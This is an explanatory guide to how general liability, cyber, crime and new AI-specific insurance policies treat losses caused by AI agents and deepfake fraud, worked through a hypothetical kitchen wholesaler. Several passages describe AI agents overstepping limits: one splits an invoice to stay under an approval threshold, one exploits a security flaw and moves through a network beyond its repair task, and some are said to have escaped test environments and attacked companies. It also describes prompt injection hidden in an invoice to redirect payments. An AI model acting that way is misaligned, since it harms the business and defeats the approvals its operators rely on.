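In January 2026 ISO introduced three endorsements that exclude losses from generative AI. All are optional, so each insurer decides whether to attach one. PropertyCasualty360, which reprints the wording, gives their scope:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
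- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk, ISO's parent company, based the definition on ones from government sources and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

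A payment agent built on a language model clearly fits the definition. A fixed rule that blocks duplicate invoices doesn't, because nobody trained it on data. A model that scores suppliers' creditworthiness is a less clear case. It produces only a number, but an insurer could argue that a number is a response.

The forms don't specify whose AI they apply to. According to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, warned that the definitions they had seen don't distinguish a company's own tools from outside services. An insurer might therefore try to deny cover for the cook's injury because the mixer's manufacturer had used a chatbot to write the wiring instructions, even if the wholesaler had never used AI.

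PropertyCasualty360 says the forms clarify that ISO never contemplated this exposure in its general liability policies. But it concludes that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because the policies didn't exclude AI before. That conclusion helps a policyholder whose policy has no AI exclusion, since an endorsement can only reduce cover that already exists.

The forms change almost nothing for the wholesaler's $40,000 loss, because general liability policies rarely covered purely financial loss anyway. Headlines such as MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* matter more to a business whose products could injure someone than to one mainly worried about an agent paying the wrong bills.

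### How far "arising out of" reaches

The cook was injured because the manufacturer wired the mixer badly, the AI agent chose that manufacturer, and the wholesaler sold the mixer without testing it. If the policy includes CG 40 47, coverage may depend on how closely AI has to be connected to the injury for the exclusion to apply.

"Arising out of" requires only a causal connection, not a direct or sole cause, according to two Pillsbury lawyers cited by MoneyGeek. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's staff reviewed and approved the drawing. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper's approval of the mixer order wouldn't necessarily preserve the wholesaler's cover.

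Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly, in favour of cover, and require insurers to write them clearly. The insurer also normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Jones Day is advising policyholders here, and narrow interpretation helps them less when a court finds the wording clear.

New York's highest court considered the phrase in a 1996 case about an exclusion for assaults, and asked whether the claim could have existed "but for" the assault. The wholesaler would probably lose under that test, because it would not have sold that mixer without the agent's order. If AI had only drafted the delivery email, the exclusion shouldn't apply, because the cook would have received the same shock without AI.

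The test also casts doubt on one of the wider warnings about these forms. Rosanes suggests that if a contractor uses AI for a single estimate, a later claim on that project could be excluded. That is plausible if the estimate specified too little steel, but the connection to a later injury is much weaker if the estimate only helped the contractor set a price. Other states' courts may read the phrase differently, and Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over it.

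### Exclusions written by individual insurers

Some insurers have written much broader AI exclusions than ISO's. The best known is W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion. According to Policyholder Pulse, it applies to errors and omissions policies and to policies that protect directors, officers and the managers of benefit plans. It matters more than the ISO forms for an AI agent's financial mistakes, because errors and omissions policies cover financial loss.

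Berkley's definition of AI, which Jones Day quotes, includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The model that scores suppliers' credit would clearly count, and so would many email spam filters. Much of the wording matches the definition in the EU's AI Act, which legislators wrote to decide which systems to regulate.

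A specimen exclusion with the same definition appears in a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association by Hopkins (2026), *AI and Policy Wordings*. It removes any claim based on, arising out of or attributable to the use of AI "by any person or entity". The list of examples includes:

- any product or service that incorporates AI;
- a failure to detect content that someone else made with AI;
- promises that a chatbot or virtual customer service agent makes.

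An errors and omissions policy with that exclusion would cover very little for a company that sells payment agents. The chatbot item would remove cover for a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada. The item on undetected content could affect an accountant who is fooled by a deepfake and sued by a client over it.

Lawyers at Haynes Boone quote another version in Dubose and Van Houten (2026), *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. It has an even looser connection to the loss but covers fewer uses of AI:

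| Exclusion | Kind of AI | Whose use | Connection to the loss | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's CG 40 47 | Generative | Not specified | "arising out of" | Injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Almost any system that infers its outputs | Anyone's | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Claims under the cover it amends, including claims for financial loss |
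| Version quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | Generative | The policyholder's | "in any way involving" | Claims, damages and defence costs |

The wholesaler would keep its cover under the Haynes Boone version if the mixer's manufacturer alone had used AI, but Berkley's version would exclude the claim no matter who had used it.

### Filed, approved and attached

Insurers licensed by a US state generally have to file a new form, such as an AI exclusion, with that state's regulator. The regulator may approve it, reject it or let it take effect without a decision. If the form takes effect, the insurer still chooses which policies to attach it to. Reports about AI exclusions often confuse filing a form with getting it approved or attaching it to policies.

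Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. They came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. An insurer that files the same form in 30 states would presumably account for 30 records, so the number of different exclusions is much smaller. Insuraviews found that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings it examined from January to April 2026. But the Trades Coverage count leaves out insurers that sell outside the state filing system.

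Approval rates vary with the sample. Insuraviews put the rate at just over 41%, with less than 1% rejected outright. The rest were presumably pending or in states that don't require a formal decision. Regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to *The Information*, cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. When regulators objected, their reasons included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

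Trades Coverage found that 2,369 of its 4,078 records, or 58%, were in force. A record in force means only that an insurer may use a form in a state. The insurer could have attached the form to 50,000 policies or to none. Rosanes (2026) seems to present this count of records as a count of commercial general liability (CGL) policies in its headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

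No one seems to have published a count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may apply only to riskier customers. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately, but Testudo was about to launch a policy to replace the cover they remove. In February 2026 most policy wordings still didn't specifically address AI, according to a Gallagher report described in Souter (2026), *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*. Most general liability policies last a year, so nearly all have come up for renewal since then, and the share with an exclusion may be much higher now.

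About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a lower policy reaches its limit. If the cook's injury leads to a $3 million judgment, the wholesaler's silent general liability policy might pay the first $1 million while its umbrella policy excludes the other $2 million. A business that checks only its main policy could miss the exclusion.

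### Cyber insurers that are clarifying their cover

Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to the August 2026 Reuters report in Claims Journal. QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI a "risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and said that losses from a conventional cyber incident remain covered even if AI causes it. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerged. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise the importance of a product that responds to such events.

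Coalition, another cyber insurer, introduced an endorsement in 2024 confirming cover for AI-related security events, including fraudulent instructions sent with deepfakes, and made the wording part of its standard policy in 2025, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*.

A single insurer can take both approaches. Chubb is among the insurers that sought to exclude AI from general liability policies, but its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to treat AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils". These positions are consistent if Chubb thinks its cyber premiums already account for attacks on software but its general liability premiums don't account for AI.

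Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, argued in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted "very limited claim activity to date". The head of Marsh's risk business, Nick Studer, added that AI often can't be separated from the other causes of a loss. Saini (2026) reports both remarks in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh has an interest in keeping cover broad because it arranges policies for businesses that want broad cover. The shortage of claims can support either side, because it suggests that exclusions may be premature but also leaves insurers with little to base a price on.

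Policies that explicitly cover AI risks can still have tight limits. In April the *Financial Times* reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted wording to restrict some AI-related payouts, according to Life Insurance International. QBE has a sublimit for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to use it without paying. A policy with a $5 million limit would pay only about $250,000 for this, according to a summary by AI Directory. QBE also offers cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, capped at 2.5% of the policy limit, according to *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* in Tom's Hardware. That would be $125,000 on the same policy.

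Whether such a sublimit adds or removes cover depends on what the policy would have paid without it. If the old wording already covered the whole bill for stolen computer use, the LLMjacking sublimit is a large cut. The $125,000 sublimit for AI Act fines adds cover if the old policy wouldn't have paid them. A London broker told Insurance Business that some UK insurers now cover AI losses up to the full policy limit, but one or two stop at around £250,000 (*Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*).

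### An agent that uses the access it was given

Cyber policies are hardest to apply when there is no attacker. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that grants an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

The company could argue that it authorized the agent only to repair flaws, so anything else the agent did was unauthorized. Cyber policies commonly cover data theft by employees who misuse their own logins, and an agent that goes beyond its task looks similar. The insurer could reply that the login was valid, that the company chose the agent's permissions, and that software is not an employee. The company might recover some costs without winning this argument, because many policies also cover accidental exposure of personal data.

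A policyholder has even less basis for a claim when the loss comes from a payment agent. When the wholesaler's agent splits a $60,000 invoice in two to stay below the approval threshold, it exposes no data, interrupts no system and uses its own login for two payments that are each within its limit. The wholesaler would have trouble identifying any event that triggers the policy.

Some insurers may explicitly exclude such cases. Claims Journal reports discussion of liability when an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. The wholesaler could instead ask for an endorsement that treats an agent's use of its access as unauthorized when it violates written instructions. That would help in scenario B if the policy also covered the resulting financial loss. It wouldn't help with the duplicate invoice in scenario A, where the agent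 followed its instructions badly but didn't break them.

If someone else's agent attacks a company, however, the attack is unauthorized access from outside, which cyber policies usually cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. But a policy that defines an attacker as a person might not cover such attacks.

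### An order for reading a policy

Cover usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, not the technology behind it, as Fenwick points out, so it helps to follow one possible loss through each policy. The reader should first put the endorsements next to the main form, because they can change any part of it, and check the edition dates. For example, the last four digits of "CG 40 47 01 26" mean January 2026. ISO revised its general liability forms in 48 jurisdictions for policies written from October 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), so a renewed policy may differ from last year's even if it has no AI endorsement.

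Suppose the wholesaler is checking whether its cyber policy, which has a crime section, covers scenario C, the $40,000 payment to a fraudster after a prompt injection. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The insuring clause sets out what the insurer promises to pay for. Here it promises to replace money lost "directly" because of a security failure. If the wholesaler were checking for the duplicate invoice instead, it could stop reading, unless an endorsement added cover for payment errors.

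2. The definitions determine whether the event counts. The wholesaler needs "security failure" to include instructions hidden in a document. It should also check "computer system", since the agent probably runs on the operator's servers, and some policies cover only systems that the policyholder owns or controls.

3. The exclusions may remove the loss without mentioning AI. One for transfers made with a valid login could be enough to defeat this claim. If there is an AI exclusion, the wholesaler should find out whether it applies when AI is only part of the cause, a question that Chubb suggests brokers ask. Jones Day recommends negotiating to delete vague phrases such as "arising out of" and to add an exception for incidental use of AI.

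4. The sublimits may be far below the policy's main limit. Here the limit is $1 million, but the crime section has a $100,000 sublimit and a $10,000 deductible. The insurer would pay $30,000.

5. The other-insurance clause matters if a second policy covers the same loss. Suppose the wholesaler also has a crime policy with a $300,000 limit for this kind of fraud, and each policy is supposed to pay only after the other. US courts usually disregard both clauses and divide the loss, often in proportion to the limits. Ignoring deductibles, the cyber insurer would pay $10,000 and the crime insurer $30,000. The wholesaler should notify both insurers promptly, because a late notice could cost it either payment.

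## Check cover for deepfakes and payments sent to fraudsters

Crime policies are the type of insurance most likely to reimburse money sent to a fraudster. They usually cover several types of loss separately, each with its own limit, so the amount a business recovers can depend on whether the fraudster manipulated a computer or deceived a bank or an employee.

- **Computer fraud** cover pays when a criminal uses a computer to take the company's money. For example, a hacker might break into the kitchen wholesaler's accounting software and replace a supplier's account number.
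- **Funds transfer fraud** cover pays when a fraudster poses as the company and tells its bank to send money, without the company knowing.
- **Social engineering fraud** cover pays when a fraudster deceives someone with authority into sending money or changing payment details, as in the deepfake video call of scenario D.

A payment that results from social engineering looks normal because the bookkeeper logs in with a genuine password and the bank does what its customer asked. Computer fraud and funds transfer fraud clauses often apply only to transfers the company didn't know about or agree to, so a payment its own staff approved tends to fall under the social engineering clause, which usually has a much lower sublimit. Insurers have some reason to keep that sublimit low, because the risk depends on how carefully staff check each request, and one convincing request can empty an account.

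A specialist at the broker HUB also says in Snape (2026), *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage*, that a claim can depend on who sent the money, where it went and how the company verifies payments.

### Sublimits and call-back conditions

A crime policy that the insurer Axis sold to a silicon manufacturer had limits of $1 million each for computer fraud and funds transfer fraud, but only $100,000 for social engineering fraud, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021). Limits of $100,000 to $250,000 for social engineering fraud are common for small and medium-sized businesses, though some insurers sell more cover.

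Insurers seldom publish a separate price for social engineering cover, because they usually sell it as part of a crime or cyber policy.

The cover often comes with a call-back condition. Before acting on new bank details, an employee has to call the supplier on a number the company already has. ISO's standard "fraudulent impersonation" endorsement lets the insurer require verification for every transfer instruction, only for those above a chosen amount, or for none. Suppose the wholesaler's policy requires a call-back above $25,000. Seeing the finance director on video in scenario D wouldn't count as verification, because the fraudster arranged that call. If the bookkeeper didn't hang up and dial the director's usual number, the insurer could refuse the whole $40,000 claim.

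When an employee phones to check a change of bank details, the source of the phone number matters. Criminals sent the oil company Apache a letter with new bank details for a supplier, and an employee checked it by calling the number on the letter. Apache then paid genuine invoices into the criminals' account. The Fifth Circuit (2016), a US federal appeals court, described the check as flawed and ruled that the computer fraud clause of Apache's policy did not cover the loss.

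In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews cites an insurance educator who said insurers were starting to look for call-back procedures specifically to counter deepfake fraud. The Law Society's *Deepfakes and the legal sector* warns British law firms that even if their cyber cover doesn't exclude AI, it may exclude losses from a failure to verify payments.

Some insurers also reward quick reporting, because banks can sometimes freeze the money before the fraudster moves it on. In 2025 the cyber insurer Coalition began offering a lower deductible to policyholders who report a fraudulent transfer within 72 hours, according to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*.

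### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction. It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

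The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police believed the fraudsters had made the footage in advance from public recordings. A Coalition researcher told Andrews that attackers need only about ten seconds of footage of a company's leader, and that most businesses can't avoid publishing that much.

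Arup doesn't appear to have said whether insurance replaced any of the money. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes the fraud as the kind of loss that newer cyber endorsements cover when they mention deepfake instructions. Even with such an endorsement, a $250,000 sublimit would have limited Arup's recovery to about 1% of its loss. The sublimit wouldn't have applied separately to each of the 15 transfers, because crime policies usually treat a series of connected acts as one loss.

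### The $129 million indictment

In the best-documented recent case, which involves many companies, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment in November 2026 of three people for allegedly using AI to steal more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), they allegedly imitated a chief executive's voice or image in calls to an employee and asked for help with a confidential deal. The fake executive then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm. The group also impersonated those lawyers, so contacting them could not verify the request.

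The three are awaiting extradition, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges. The alleged losses include $11.6 million at a British financial technology company, $5.2 million at a pet food company in Florida and $4.8 million at a hospital system in Missouri. The smallest of the six alleged losses that ABC News lists, $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island, is more than ten times a $250,000 sublimit. According to Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits*, the case shows how limited insurance for social engineering is.

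### How wording has decided claims

Businesses that approved a fraudulent payment often try to claim under the computer fraud clause because the sublimit that would otherwise apply is low. US courts have reached different results on these claims, partly because the policies differed and partly because courts interpret them under state law, which varies.

Medidata, a software company, lost $4.8 million after fraudsters sent employees emails that appeared to come from a senior colleague and told them to transfer money for an acquisition. The employees did so the same day. Medidata's policy covered transfers that resulted from a fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system or a change to data in it. The insurer argued that the policy didn't cover the loss because this wording meant hacking, and nobody had hacked Medidata.

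In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for Medidata. The court found that the fraudsters had put data into the email system in the form of code that disguised the sender, and that this code changed how the messages appeared. It also found that the employees' actions didn't break the link between the emails and the loss, because they believed they were obeying a senior colleague. Medidata kept an award of $5.8 million, including interest. The decision doesn't bind later courts.

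A week later, the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety* (2018). A Michigan manufacturer had sent about $834,000 to a fraudster who posed by email as its Chinese supplier and gave new bank details. The company had no procedure for checking such changes, and two employees took part in each transfer. Its policy defined computer fraud broadly, as the "use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The court held that a deceptive email was enough to meet this definition, and that the insurer could have limited it to hacking.

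The insurer, Travelers, also argued that the company hadn't suffered a direct loss, since it owed the supplier the money anyway. The court disagreed. It said that if someone takes out five dollars to repay a friend and a thief snatches the bill, the thief has still caused a direct loss. That reasoning would help the wholesaler in scenario C, where it pays a fraudster and still owes the real supplier.

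Mississippi Silicon, the company with the Axis policy, had less success. In October 2017 its chief financial officer received an email, apparently from a regular supplier, with new bank details. The email contained genuine earlier correspondence, because the fraudsters had been monitoring the company's messages. The company sent $1.026 million in two transfers. One employee started each transfer, a second confirmed it online, and a third approved it by phone with the bank.

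Axis paid the $100,000 social engineering sublimit. The company sued for the $1 million limit of the computer fraud clause and lost. The Fifth Circuit held that the fraudsters hadn't entered any data or program that could make the computer system act by itself. The clause also covered only transfers made "without the Insured Entity's knowledge or consent", and three employees had approved the transfers. The company's safeguard of requiring three approvals therefore helped defeat its claim, leaving about $926,000 of its loss uncovered.

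Mississippi Silicon argued that the clause should apply because the company knew about the transfers but not the fraud. The lower court in Medidata's case had accepted a similar argument about a funds transfer clause, because fraudsters had tricked the company into consenting, but other courts have rejected it. Mississippi Silicon's case isn't a binding precedent, but a business whose policy says "knowledge or consent" shouldn't count on the higher limit for payments its staff approve.

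### When the deceived party is an AI agent

These disputes were about deceived employees, and no court seems to have decided whether the same clauses cover a deceived AI agent. Suppose the wholesaler has the Axis wording, and its agent pays a fraudster because of a prompt injection in an invoice, as in scenario C, without any employee looking at the invoice or approving the payment.

| Clause in the Axis policy | Reading that gives cover | Reading that denies cover |
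|---|---|---|
| Social engineering fraud, $100,000 | An employee set up the agent and relied on it in good faith, so the fraudster deceived the employee through a tool | The clause requires "an Employee" to act on the false instruction, and software is not an employee |
| Computer fraud, $1 million | Hidden instructions made a computer send money, and nobody at the wholesaler knew | The wholesaler authorized the agent to pay invoices, so it consented to the payment in advance |

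The case against cover looks stronger for the social engineering clause. Crime policies commonly define an employee as a natural person whom the company pays and directs. The wording was more flexible in another case that the Fifth Circuit describes, where the policy covered a fraudulent instruction "initially received by" the company. That phrase doesn't obviously require a human to read the instruction, but the instruction had to appear to come from an employee, so an invoice from a fake supplier wouldn't qualify.

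The computer fraud clause is more promising. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it covers cases where "a computer itself is tricked" into transferring the company's money without the company's knowledge. That phrase describes scenario C well, though the judges were probably not thinking of AI agents. The hidden text in the invoice directs the agent's behaviour, whereas the emails to Mississippi Silicon had no effect until a person read them. The argument is weaker if the invoice contains no hidden instructions and the agent accepts a false account number, as a bookkeeper might.

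An insurer could still argue that the agent's payments were the company's own, because paying invoices was the agent's job. It could also point out that the Axis policy covers only computer systems that the policyholder operates, which might not include the agent's.

The wholesaler might therefore exchange fairly reliable cover of $100,000 for an uncertain claim to $1 million by removing the bookkeeper. The higher limit does not help with a $40,000 loss, and the wholesaler might recover nothing. If the agent only prepares payments and the bookkeeper approves them in good faith, the $100,000 sublimit probably still applies.

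The wholesaler would have a better claim under the Travelers policy from the American Tooling case, because the fraudster used a computer to send the invoice and the invoice caused a transfer. That policy also excluded some losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the company's system. This would be hard to apply to an AI agent, which isn't a natural person. The court found that the exclusion didn't apply to American Tooling, but for a different reason.

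The closest case to one in which a machine is deceived involved prepaid debit cards. Fraudsters manipulated a company's automated system into crediting the same value twice, as the Sixth Circuit recounts. Another appeals court accepted that this was computer fraud but refused cover because the loss wasn't direct. The company had first moved the money to an account it still controlled, and the money left that account only after the fraudsters had spent it with the cards. The same problem might arise if an agent first tops up a digital wallet from which the fraudster later collects, but not if it pays the fraudster's bank account directly.

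A call-back condition is also a problem if it requires an employee to make the call. The wholesaler could program its agent to hold any payment to new bank details until the bookkeeper has called the supplier. It could also ask the insurer to state in an endorsement that the social engineering clause applies when a fraudster deceives software acting for the company.

### What deepfake endorsements pay for

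An endorsement that mentions deepfakes doesn't necessarily replace stolen money. Coalition's 2024 wording on fraudulent transfers can do that, but its separate Deepfake Response Endorsement, which Coalition (2025) announced that December, pays for three services:

- a forensic firm's analysis of the suspected deepfake, with a written report;
- legal work to have it removed from online platforms;
- help from a public relations firm.

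Suppose someone posts a fake video in which the wholesaler's director admits that its ovens catch fire. The endorsement would pay for experts to examine the video, lawyers to get it taken down and publicists to answer it. In its announcement, Coalition doesn't mention compensation for the orders that restaurants cancel in the meantime.

Cover also depends on how the policy defines a deepfake. CyberScoop's *Organizations can now buy cyber insurance that covers deepfakes* quotes Coalition's definition, which includes AI-made video, images or audio that falsely depict a past or present executive or employee, or misrepresent the company's products or services. That would include a cloned voice of the wholesaler's finance director, but probably not a cloned voice of a supplier's sales manager, an email written by AI or a prompt injection. This limits access to the three services, but the wholesaler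 could still claim for a stolen payment if the policy's transfer fraud section covers it.

Coalition suggests that business leaders ask their brokers whether a policy gives access to forensic and public relations help after a deepfake, or only reimburses money. A company mainly worried about its payments should ask whether the policy reimburses lost money, or only gives access to such help. Other insurers are adding similar cover. BOXX Insurance added cover for AI and deepfakes to its cyber policy for businesses in July 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy*). *Deepfake deception*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, warns that without a security breach, a deepfake loss may fall under narrower crime or media cover, or under no policy at all.

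A fraudster can also impersonate the wholesaler and persuade a restaurant to send its payment to the wrong account. The wholesaler is left with an unpaid bill, and cover for money it sends to fraudsters doesn't help because the restaurant sent the money. The Law Society describes separate cover for this, called phishing loss, which pays when an impersonation prevents a firm from collecting money it is owed.

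### Claims for transfer fraud

Coalition's 2025 figures, published in 2026, give a good idea of how often businesses claim for these frauds. They come from more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Coalition uses "funds transfer fraud" for all fraudulent transfers, including those that result from social engineering, so the term is much broader than the clause of that name in a crime policy.

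About 0.42% of policyholders had such a claim during the year, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). The rate fell 18% from 2024, and the average loss fell 14%.

| Transfer fraud claims at Coalition, 2025 | Share of claims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All transfer fraud | 100% | $141,000 |
| Social engineering | 71% | $127,000 |
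| False instructions sent directly to a bank | 20% | $218,000 |

Multiplying the overall rate by the average loss gives about $590 per policyholder a year. This only roughly indicates what the cover costs an insurer, because deductibles and sublimits reduce what it pays, and large companies can lose much more than small ones.

The average social engineering loss is above the $100,000 sublimit in the Axis policy. But a few very large losses usually raise averages like this one, so most losses may be smaller than the sublimit.

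Policyholders got some money back in 32% of the reported transfer frauds. The average recovery was $202,000, more than the average loss. This may be because banks and police try harder to trace large transfers, or because Coalition calculates losses after subtracting what it recovers. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that recovery often depends on what happens in the first 48 hours.

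### The FBI's count of AI fraud

The FBI published a separate total for AI-related fraud for the first time in its report on 2025. People and businesses filed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These made up 2% of all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

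Most of the AI-related losses had little to do with company payments. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, leaving $261 million for every other kind of fraud. Victims lost $3 billion in 2025 to business email compromise, the FBI's category for fraudulent business payments, according to its complaint centre, IC3. Even if all of the remaining $261 million were in that category, complaints that mentioned AI would account for less than 9% of its losses.

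According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told *The Register* that it identifies AI-related complaints from complainants' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. A victim who never suspected a cloned voice wouldn't mention one. Some victims may also blame AI for a fraud that a human impersonator committed, which would inflate the count.

### Why few claims are clearly deepfakes

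Surveys suggest that companies encounter deepfakes much more often than they file insurance claims for them. Gartner surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026, and 41% reported at least one social engineering incident in the past year with a deepfake on an audio call, while 36% reported one on a video call. But Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that these figures include attempts that employees detected. Email attacks were more common, at 79%.

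Shelley Ma, head of incident response at Coalition, told CyberScoop in December 2025 that 98% of the company's claims involved no advanced use of AI. She said the company had spotted deepfakes in only a "handful" of cases, mostly with AI-generated voice or text, because simpler methods still work.

That handful could leave out deepfakes that nobody recognised. Few companies record their phone or video calls, so there may be nothing for a forensic firm to examine. Even a recording may not show whether a call was faked, because detection tools make mistakes. Fraudsters also combine methods. If a fake invoice arrives by email, a cloned voice confirms it by phone and the bookkeeper pays, it isn't clear whether the invoice or the call caused the loss.

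An insurer often has no reason to find out whether a fraudster's voice was synthetic. If a social engineering clause pays the same for a synthetic voice as for a human mimic, investigating only adds to the cost of the claim. But if the policy has a separate sublimit or exclusion for AI, the insurer may want to prove that the voice was synthetic, while the policyholder may prefer that this can't be determined.

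Coalition's falling claim rate is some evidence against a surge of successful deepfake fraud among its customers in 2025, although attempts could have increased while better payment checks stopped more of them. Ma expected fraudsters to use AI regularly in payment fraud against small and medium-sized businesses within 12 to 24 months, or between December 2026 and December 2027.

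## Compare policies written for AI agents

The kitchen wholesaler's existing policies probably won't replace money its agent pays out by mistake, and may not replace money the agent sends to a fraudster. Several insurers now offer affirmative AI cover, which explicitly states which AI losses it pays for. But most of these products pay only when somebody else claims against the policyholder, and many are for companies that sell AI rather than use it.

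Three losses help to compare the products:

- A duplicate payment. The agent pays a second copy of a $40,000 invoice, and the supplier goes bankrupt.
- A refund outside policy. The wholesaler accepts returns for 30 days, but its customer service agent refunds a restaurant $9,000 for an oven bought eight months ago.
- A redirected payment. A prompt injection in an invoice makes the agent send $40,000 to a fraudster.

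### Cowbell's policy for businesses that use agents

In November 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell announced the product closest to the wholesaler's needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes it as a standalone policy for US businesses whose agents handle customer service, payments and other core work. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027, so nobody can have claimed on it yet.

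The policy applies after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorized scope, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or failing to stay within established controls. Manipulation by an attacker and model drift (a decline in a model's performance over time) also count, and none of these incidents has to involve a security breach.

Cowbell says the policy can repay misdirected money under its cover for "Direct Transaction Loss", which it describes as "unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures". This cover is narrower than the definition of an AI Incident, because inaccurate output isn't one of the three causes.

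The difference could decide whether the claim for the duplicate payment is paid. The wholesaler lets its agent pay invoices of up to $50,000 without approval. When the agent mistakes the copy for a new bill, it produces an inaccurate output, which counts as an AI Incident. But nobody manipulated the agent, and the payment didn't need approval, so the wholesaler would have to argue that a control failed. That would be hard if it never had a check for duplicates.

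Cowbell's own example is almost the same loss as the wholesaler's. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an accounts payable agent that misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments without human sign-off, after which a supplier goes into liquidation. Unlike the wholesaler's payments, these needed an approval they didn't get, so the wholesaler's finance director may have weakened a future claim by raising the approval threshold.

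The word "unrecovered" also leaves it unclear when Cowbell would pay. A bankrupt supplier might repay 10% of its debts two years later. The wholesaler should ask whether Cowbell would pay the $40,000 promptly and collect the $4,000 when it arrives, or wait until the final loss is known.

The policy may also pay for investigating and containing an incident, correcting wrong output, and AI usage charges that a looping agent or a thief runs up. In another of Cowbell's examples, a quoting agent keeps launching more agents and sending customers incorrect quotes while usage charges increase.

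For claims by others, Cowbell lists discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. The restaurant's $15,000 claim for its delayed opening isn't on that list, but the list isn't complete. Cowbell also gives an example of a purely financial loss like the restaurant's, in which clients sue a bookkeeping firm over tax penalties after its agent used outdated rates.

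Cowbell's announcement doesn't state a limit, a price, any exclusions or which insurer carries the risk. It says only that cover "may include" each item, so a policy could omit some items or put a low sublimit on them. Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis, so the wording may not appear in any state filing. If a non-admitted insurer fails, the state's guaranty fund usually won't pay its claims.

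Larger companies can instead get AI cover as part of a cyber policy, Cowbell Prime One. It offers companies with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion up to $10 million in cover, including affirmative cover for AI incidents, according to SC Media's *Cowbell Cyber launches new insurance for advanced digital risks*.

### Cover that depends on a certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to a safety certificate called AIUC-1. When AIUC launched in July 2025, it planned to combine a standard, independent audits and liability cover, and to offer better terms for safer systems, according to Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Reinsurance News reports that, according to AIUC, the insurance covers AI vendors and their customers if an agent fails.

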